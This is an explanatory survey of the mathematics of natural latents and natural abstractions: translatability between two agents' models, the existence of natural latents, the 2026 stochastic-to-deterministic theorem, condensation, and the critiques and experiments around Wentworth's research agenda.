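The observed frequency of heads is nearly equal to the bias but works less well, failing both 2023 conditions when each flip is an observable. Anyone who knows the exact frequency over 1,000 flips and sees 999 of them can work out the last one by subtraction. *Natural Latents: The Math* avoids this by drawing a random value from the distribution of the bias given the flips, which blurs the digits that would reveal the last flip. It also warns that the most subtle mistakes in using natural latents tend to come from this point.

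### Translating between two models

The paper applies the theorem to two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Their latents may be completely different. The translatability theorem assumes that:

- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X_1 and X_2, so their distributions P(X_1,X_2) are identical.
- They divide what they observe into X_1 and X_2 in the same way.
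- Alice's latent mediates between X_1 and X_2, and so does Bob's.

Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" half is the mediator theorem with Bob's latent as the mediator. For the "only if" half, suppose Bob uses X_1 as his latent. This is allowed because X_1 has no uncertainty left once its own value is known, and so cannot depend on X_2. Alice's latent must then be a function of X_1. Bob could also have used X_2, so Alice's latent must be a function of X_2 as well, and being a function of each is the redundancy condition.

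The "only if" half therefore relies on the case where Bob does not summarize. If Bob had to use a compact latent, Alice might be able to guarantee translation under weaker conditions, so the paper claims that its conditions are the most general only "absent further constraints".

The theorem also guarantees only that the information is present, and finding it could be hard. If Bob's latent is a complete recording of X_1, it contains Alice's concept, but Bob may never have computed that concept. A reviewer of *Natural Latents: The Math* gave the example of a learner with enough computing power to drop the concept of a tree and keep a full catalogue of tree types. The theorem still holds for that learner, but the reviewer thought such cases were less of a problem for communication than for interpretability, where researchers try to read concepts out of a trained network.

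The same reasoning applies to scientific theories. A concept that is a natural latent over two parts of the world will carry over to any later theory that makes the same predictions about those parts and explains all the dependence between them.

### When natural latents exist

Many systems have no natural latent. In the exact case, strict redundancy requires functions f_1 and f_2 such that

Λ = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) with probability 1

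Exact redundancy requires a quantity that X_1 and X_2 each determine on their own, which is the deterministic constraint in the Telephone Theorem. Mediation also requires X_1 and X_2 to be independent given the value of that quantity. An exact natural latent exists if and only if some quantity meets both requirements.

The joint probabilities of X_1 and X_2 form a table with a row for each value of X_1 and a column for each value of X_2. A natural latent exists only if the rows and columns can be reordered so that all the nonzero entries fall into separate rectangular blocks, with X_1 and X_2 independent inside each block. The natural latent is the label of the block. If no entry is zero, there is only one block, so a natural latent exists only if X_1 and X_2 are independent.

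Real systems rarely contain exact zeros, so the useful cases are approximate. For example, two chunks of gas at equilibrium will almost never give temperatures ten degrees apart. Another promising case is a Markov chain that, over T steps, almost certainly conserves one part of its state and forgets the rest. The conserved part should then be an approximate natural latent between the first state and the state T steps later, which is close to a finite version of the Telephone Theorem.

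*Natural Latents: The Math* gives two single flips of a coin of unknown bias as an example where no good natural latent exists. Errors in such cases should be compared with the information that the observables share, because their absolute size in bits can be misleading. With a uniform prior over the bias, the two flips share only 0.08 bits, so a constant latent has a mediation error of just 0.08 bits and no redundancy error, even though it explains nothing.

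Wentworth and Lorell also looked for a way to compute natural latents. In 2023 they conjectured that if a system has a natural latent, one can be found by redrawing every observable at once, each from its distribution given all the others, and taking the full set of redrawn values. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) proved this for latents that can be recovered from any single observable in a system of three or more.

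A largest redundant latent can exist even where no natural latent does. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* (May 2025) offered a prize for a proof, with reasonable error bounds, that any two variables have a largest redundant latent that is approximately deterministic.

### From stochastic to deterministic latents

The stochastic conditions are easier to test on data, while the deterministic ones give cleaner guarantees, so it would be useful if the existence of a good stochastic latent always implied the existence of a good deterministic one. This is true in the exact case, because one can discard the noise and keep the block label. The approximate case was not settled until August 2026.

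A reader of one of the posts suggested the example of a bathroom whose temperature affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether someone has goose pimples. Given the temperature, the two are roughly independent, and once one is known, the other adds little information about the temperature. But nobody can read the exact temperature off a mirror. The deterministic latent would be something like whether the room is above a certain temperature, and this works only if the mirror and the skin change at about the same temperature.

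Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof in April 2025 and announced their own in August. The first part, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), replaces Λ with a new latent drawn from P(Λ|X_1). The new latent satisfies one of the redundancy conditions exactly, and the theorem was that it still approximately satisfies the other. The second part, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), improves the new latent until no error can fall without another rising, then makes it deterministic by merging any of its values that imply the same distribution for X_1.

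In October 2025 Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that the first part was wrong. It measured errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can be very large when one distribution gives a tiny probability to something the other makes fairly likely. Two weeks later Lorell proved a version using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and so never exceeds one bit. Under that measure, each error of the new latent is at most five times the sum of the old errors. This result restored the resampling step but not the main result. The mistake did not affect the theorems in the September 2025 paper, because they start from deterministic latents. But Wentworth and Lorell had built that paper around deterministic latents partly because they believed they had proved the implication.

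Gillen and Harwood then worked on the problem themselves. Harwood pointed out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that two trivial deterministic latents are always available. A constant has a total error of I(X_1;X_2), and a copy of X_1 has a total error of H(X_1|X_2). For a fair coin and a written record that is wrong 10% of the time, these errors are 0.53 and 0.47 bits. In Gillen's numerical searches, the best deterministic latent was close to the better of the two trivial ones, and its total error never seemed to exceed about twice that of the best stochastic latent.

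Lorell published a proof of the full result on 11 August 2026, after about a month of work with frontier language models. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that for any stochastic latent over two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most a constant C times as large. The first proof had C = 1,771. Contributors soon lowered it to 96 and showed that it cannot be less than 1.948. Another contributor, working mainly with GPT-5.6, proved a version for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number.

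The theorem has to add the errors together. For the coin and its record, a latent could reveal the coin 1% of the time and otherwise be blank. Its mediation error would be 1% lower than a constant's, and its redundancy error would be only 0.005 bits. A deterministic latent with a mediation error at least as low must have a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, about a hundred times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the reveal becomes rarer. The constant's total error, however, is almost as low as the random latent's.

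The constant C is still too large for many uses. In the example with two batches of 1,000 flips, the exact bias has a total stochastic error of about one bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most about 96 bits. A constant latent has an error of only 3.9 bits. If C were near 2, as the numerical searches suggest, the theorem would be informative in this example.

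### Condensation

A single latent often can't capture what the parts of a system have in common. Suppose a coin flip decides whether three words are all about animals or all about tools, and a second flip decides whether the first two are both singular or both plural. The third word's number is random. These three words have no exact natural latent. A latent that contains only the topic does not mediate, because the first two words still share their number, and one that also contains that number isn't redundant, because the third word gives no information about it.

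Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) handles such cases with many latents, each assigned to a particular set of observables. In this example, the topic is assigned to all three words, the shared number to the first two, and whatever is particular to a word to that word alone. Every observable must be recoverable from the latents assigned to it.

Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook that has any of those tags, and the less text this takes, the better. Formally, the questions are observables and the notebooks are latents. The amount of text for a set of observables is the entropy of all the latents assigned to any of them, where each latent is encoded using those with wider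 tags. This amount is never less than the joint entropy of the observables, and a condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every set.

*Elementary Condensation* (2026) works through a simpler case, in which three words share one topic bit and each has one further bit of its own. Storing every word separately takes 2 bits per word, so answering a question about the first two takes 4 bits, although together they contain only 3. If the topic is stored once and tagged with all three words, every question takes the fewest bits possible. If the topic is tagged with only the second and third words, the first word needs its own copy, and the question about the first two takes 4 bits again.

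Eisenstat proved that if two perfect condensations have the same observables, then for each set of observables, the latents assigned to that set or to any larger set containing it carry the same information in both. An approximate version of the theorem covers nearly perfect condensations. Natural latents are a special case. Assigning an exact natural latent to all the observables, and the remaining detail of each observable to a latent of its own, gives a perfect condensation.

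Another problem, which Demski notes, is that some systems have no perfect condensation, or even an approximately perfect one. One example is two fair coin tosses and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of the three are independent, so no two share information that could go in a shared notebook. But any two determine the third, so three separate notebooks hold 3 bits when 2 would be enough. The theory also does not account for the amount of computation required, and it gives no algorithm for finding a good condensation.

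## Outside assessments since 2023 and how far they have been answered

The fullest outside assessment is still *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, which Chan, Lang and Jenner published in March 2023 after checking their understanding with Wentworth. They separated two claims that people often conflated. The universality hypothesis holds that most cognitive systems learn and use similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis holds that these abstractions are functions of information that many parts of a system share. The first could be true and the second false if, for example, people and AI systems all learn the concept of a tree but redundancy is the wrong way to define it.

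They then broke the two claims into smaller ones. One of these, which Wentworth's usual breakdown left out, is that the abstractions minds use form a roughly discrete set. A gear has a rotation speed ω and a temperature T, but a mind could instead track ω^α T^β for any numbers α and β. Every such mixture is redundant across the gear, so redundancy alone doesn't explain why nobody uses one. Natural latents don't explain it either, because if ω and T together are a natural latent, so is any other pair of numbers that carries the same information. The theorems determine the total information but not how a mind divides it into concepts.

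Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote formal proofs only for the Telephone Theorem and the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. They left the claims about resampling and minimal latents as sketches and advised readers not to treat the theorems as significant evidence for most of the key claims. Wentworth replied that he basically agreed.

### The open questions

Wentworth answered the critique in a comment under the post. Four of its questions matter most for the formalism.

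| Question | Wentworth's reply in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Representation: is the shared information in a usable form? | Agreed, and was working on it | Open |
| Variables: what decides how to divide a system into parts? | The local structure of physics gives a strongly preferred division | The natural latent theorems assume a division |
| Limits: do the results hold at finite distances? | Agreed, and was working on it | Solved for the main theorems, but when natural latents exist is still largely open |
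| Experiments: where are the tests? | The unsettled details were also the hardest to measure | A few small experiments, mostly without write-ups |

The critique's example for representation is a one-way permutation, a function that shuffles a set of values in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If f is such a function, then f(X) carries all the information in X:

I(X; f(X)) = H(X)

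Yet someone who has only f(X) can't recover X. The hope behind universality is that a person could recognize an AI system's concept of a tree, and mutual information doesn't measure whether they could. Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed to existing versions of information theory that account for limits on computation, but thought adapting the results to them might need significant extra work.

Natural latents have the same problem, because scrambling Λ with a one-way permutation changes none of the entropies in the mediation and redundancy conditions. The scrambled version is exactly as natural as the original, and the translatability theorem would still be true if one agent held the concept only in encrypted form. Wentworth and Lorell therefore promise translation only "in principle", and leave the agents to work out which words refer to which latents.

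On the choice of variables, the critique gives the example of two particles that are always on the same side of some point. To add numbers, suppose a coin toss puts both particles about 10 metres to the left or right of a wall, and each position has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one metre. The two positions share one bit, the side of the wall, and that bit is a natural latent with almost no error. The same particles can also be described by their centre of mass and separation. The separation depends only on the difference between the two errors, which is independent of both their average and the coin toss. These new variables therefore share no information, and their only deterministic natural latent is a constant.

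Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which makes one way of dividing up the world strongly preferable. He argued that a description mixing the states of five distant patches of space makes little sense, that an agent won't normally get one from its senses, and that how an observer describes the inside of each patch doesn't matter. This last point holds for natural latents, since relabelling the values of X_1 alone leaves every error unchanged. But one of the critics answered that physicists find the centre of mass a perfectly reasonable variable, and that many overlapping local changes can add up to a change that mixes everything. A physicist who works on dividing quantum wavefunctions into branches commented that the same difficulty arises there, and that several researchers deal with it as Wentworth does, by starting from regions of space.

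Locality is a reasonable starting point for a gas but less helpful for a dog. A single atom of a dog could just as well belong to a cat, so if the observables are atoms, "dog" fails the strict redundancy condition completely. Another reader raised the number three. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water are on a floor, nobody could infer the number from any one of them.

Wentworth agreed that full redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday abstractions. He suggested asking whether someone could recognize a dog from most random samples of, say, 2% of its atoms. The obvious version of this condition fails because a message can be scattered over many variables so that any 2% of them reveal it while a single one reveals nothing. This requires each variable to hold an enormous amount of information, so limiting the size of the variables might fix the problem. He described this as an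 active topic.

### Finite distances and Soares's review

Chan, Lang and Jenner returned to the gear example to illustrate the problem with infinite limits. The gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but it can't be inferred from another galaxy, because of noise, or at the heat death of the universe. Most interesting abstractions are like this, so a theorem about what information survives at infinite distance could miss nearly all of them.

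Natural latents largely remove this objection. If the observables are two patches of the gear, rotation speed is a good natural latent and distant galaxies are irrelevant. If the observables are the gear and a distant galaxy, they share almost no information to summarize. The critics' further question, whether levels of abstraction are clearly separate or blend into each other, remains open. The levels are clearly separate in a Markov chain that conserves one part of its state and quickly loses information about the rest, but no theorem shows how common such systems are.

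The word "distance" also caused a misunderstanding. One critic argued that the information relevant far from an object covers only its outward appearance, so a mind that learned the concept of a diamond this way would count anything equally hard, shiny and dense as a diamond. Wentworth gave the DNA sequence of a tree species as a counterexample. The sequence is hidden inside the trees, but trees far apart share it because they inherited it from common ancestors, and biologists had a concept for it before anyone could read it.

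Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on risks from advanced AI, raised the problem of infinite limits more bluntly in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, also from March 2023. Soares shared Wentworth's hope that concepts like "window" are at least somewhat like the energy of a gas. Even a far more intelligent predictor could not find a better guide than that energy to one particle's velocity much later, unless it simulated every collision from a nearly perfect measurement.

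Soares then tried to apply one of Wentworth's resampling theorems to windows. In this version, given the conserved quantities F(X), any finite-entropy function of the system shares almost no information with the variables far enough along an infinite sequence. Soares tried a sequence that repeats the same variable forever. Wentworth replied that the variables must all be different, so the theorem requires infinitely many of them. Soares next found an infinite system in which the mutual information in the limit differed from the limit of the mutual information in finite approximations. He pointed out that "There are only finitely many windows!" and asked how he could learn anything about them from such a theorem.

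His second technical complaint was that the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem assumes that a small summary of the data exists, which is what needed to be explained. Wentworth had been confusing the size of this summary with the size of the latent it gives information about, and he conceded "a great big gap in the current theorems".

The 2025 theorems apply to two windows as well as to two million. They also say something about size. If a latent Λ satisfies the strict redundancy condition, then

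H(Λ) ≤ I(X_1;X_2) + H(Λ|X_1) + H(Λ|X_2)

Apart from the errors, Λ can't contain more bits than the observables share. Soares's question about small summaries therefore becomes one about how much different parts of the world have in common, which is still an empirical question. Soares also wanted the summaries to be easy to compute, and this bound doesn't limit how hard they are to compute.

Soares also worried that it is circular to define "window" as whatever one can infer about a window from the other windows. In reply to a similar objection elsewhere, Wentworth compared the definition to a clustering algorithm, which assigns each point to a cluster using the clusters' parameters, such as their centres, and computes those parameters from the assignments. The assignments and parameters depend on each other, but this gives two different equations in two unknowns, which typically have only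 a few solutions. This seems a good answer to the circularity objection, but as Wentworth acknowledged, it doesn't determine which features of the points to measure, so the problem of choosing variables remains.

The review's harshest criticism was that Wentworth had oversold his results. A commenter who regularly asked him about his progress disagreed, saying Wentworth had always described the mathematics as tentative. Soares replied that Wentworth had given him the same caveats but had still oversold the results. Wentworth accepted part of this, saying that they had talked when his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was at a peak.

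### Experiments

Wentworth started the project to test the hypothesis, and Chan, Lang and Jenner found it worrying that almost two years later nobody had run a major test. Wentworth had done some small experiments. He and Jeffery Andrade tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours, but this "basically did not work". He also tried to calculate "local" natural abstractions in a neural network that generates images, which he said worked quite well. He had published neither experiment by the time of the critique, and the image network result is hard to judge without a write-up. In the summer of 2022 he ran relatively simple checks on networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. He was checking for information at a distance, so he didn't test redundancy or minimal latents.

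The critics proposed a more ambitious experiment on the same digits. It has two parts.

1. Train a model of the probability of each 784-pixel image. Then train a second network to compress an image into a latent that has as few bits as possible but still makes every pixel independent of the others. If minimal latents match human concepts, the latent should encode which digit it is and something about the handwriting.
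2. Start with an image and repeatedly resample its pixels, each given all the others. If redundant information matches minimal latents, the image should turn into an idealized digit of the same value and in the same style.

They listed serious problems with their own design. The writer's intention, which explains most of the image, is not one of the pixels, so the experiment can't test the Telephone Theorem. The trained model may also give high probability to images that don't look like digits. And the latent might encode the digit in a form nobody can read, which is the same representation problem as before.

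Wentworth liked the idea but defended his priorities. He cared more about getting the right answers quickly than about defensible proof, and for the details he was still working out, it was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing. That is a fair reason to delay a large experiment but a weaker one for leaving small ones unpublished, since other people could have learned from the failure in the Game of Life.

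The two natural latent conditions should make a test easier to design. A researcher could take the left and right halves of an image as the observables, then check whether some variable inside a trained network can be inferred from each half alone and whether the halves are independent given that variable. In *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, the interviewer recalls Wentworth saying in a funding application that he might release products that test his hypotheses. But the 2025 paper's only worked numerical example is the biased coin, and no test of natural latents on a trained network seems to have been published by late 2026, although a small one could easily have been missed.

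### Whether networks converge

Other researchers have produced most of the evidence on universality, which Chan, Lang and Jenner described as mixed in 2023. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar circuits, and researchers can often align the internal representations of separately trained networks. But Li and colleagues (2015) found several features that different networks did not share, and McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found that separate training runs of the language model BERT generalized differently. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found that networks trained on an algebra task learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and the same data in the same order.

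More recent summaries are more favourable. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) says past research has shown that networks of different architectures and sizes learn remarkably similar representations, even from different data sources. Wentworth and Lorell cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024), which argues that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They also cite the success of merging separate networks into one. Merging is weaker evidence than it looks, because the merged networks are often modified copies of the same original and so start with the same representations.

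A later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum accepts that networks are converging but disputes the explanation. Current systems learn from photographs and text that people made about things they found interesting. Two networks may agree on the concept of a car simply because both learned from human records of cars. A network trained only on quantum simulations or protein folding might end up with quite different concepts. The "reflection hypothesis" in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, that a well-trained network's activity mirrors the structure of its training data, also fits this explanation. The explanation matters a great deal for the claim that almost any capable mind would learn human concepts, though it may hardly matter to someone looking for those concepts inside a network trained on human data.

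None of this evidence tests the mathematics directly. Networks could have similar representations even if the information they share satisfies neither mediation nor redundancy. Dissimilar representations wouldn't refute the theorems either, because one network could contain another's latent in scrambled form. Wentworth and Lorell give two arguments, which they acknowledge are intuitive, for expecting learned concepts to be natural latents. A system that has to predict one thing from another through a narrow channel should favour the smallest mediator, and a system that can't rely on any single input should favour information that many inputs share.

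### Different senses and different goals

Soares guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows would admit a great many natural abstractions, and that which ones a mind notices would depend on its architecture, training and goals. Soto put a version of this to Wentworth in their conversation about pressure, arguing that an observer's senses determine which states of a gas it can tell apart, so an observer with different senses could have different summaries. Wentworth agreed, but expected the differences to shrink as observers become more capable. People can't see infrared light, for example, but have found ways to detect it and now have a useful concept of it.

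He made a similar argument about goals. In a game where the players learn only near the end how to win, they benefit from gathering resources and information that would help with many possible objectives. With goals of this kind, it helps to have a general ability to pick up new abstractions when they become useful.

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a 2024 post, argues that when minds share abstractions, they do so almost entirely because the minds themselves are similar. Its main example is a game in which a player moves a cursor around a grid of 36 black or white pixels and flips their colours. Player A scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Player B scores for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the central square. If both have to use short programs, A will probably learn the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", while B learns "rim" and "middle".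 A player with unlimited memory could list the right move for every pixel and learn none of these concepts.

The example shows that some useful concepts come from goals. It is less damaging to natural latents, because the grid starts in a random configuration, and if the pixels are independent, they share no information for a natural latent to capture. A commenter suggested putting both players on the same board, where A would have to learn about the rim to predict B. The formalism gives a similar result when one of the players has finished a game alone and an observer doesn't know which. Both top corners are black if it was A and white if it was B, so the player's identity is an exact natural latent between the two corners.

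Wentworth replied to the post that one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to find capable, general-purpose minds that failed to converge in mostly the same environment, even if their senses, constraints and goals differed. Less capable minds should use different subsets of the same discrete set of abstractions. This is more definite than the claim that "most" cognitive systems converge, which a commenter on the 2023 critique had called hard to test because any exception could be dismissed as one of the few. But testing it requires an independent measure of general capability, because without one a defender could always say that a mind that failed to converge wasn't general enough.

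Wentworth expects that avoiding natural abstractions would take a mind exponentially more computation or data, though he doesn't claim it is impossible. The natural latent theorems don't address how much computation or data learning requires. Vanessa Kosoy, who directs AI research at the organization ALTER, made a related criticism of the whole programme. She argued that if all minds are supposed to learn the same abstractions, the theory should cover which abstractions a learner can acquire, and how many examples and how much computation it needs. The lack of such an account seems to be the most important gap that the 2023 critique did not emphasize, and the later mathematics has not filled it.

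Jenner later wrote that he still stood by the critique but was less sure it had been useful. He regretted burying the main disagreement in a comprehensive list. He thought the exchange in the comments had made the two sides seem close to agreement, while Wentworth's writing remained "wildly more optimistic than my views". He also had the impression that researchers now discussed natural abstractions much less than in 2023. He guessed that this was partly because Wentworth was writing less about them and no longer mentored new researchers in the training programme MATS, and partly because attention had shifted to other areas of AI safety, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities.
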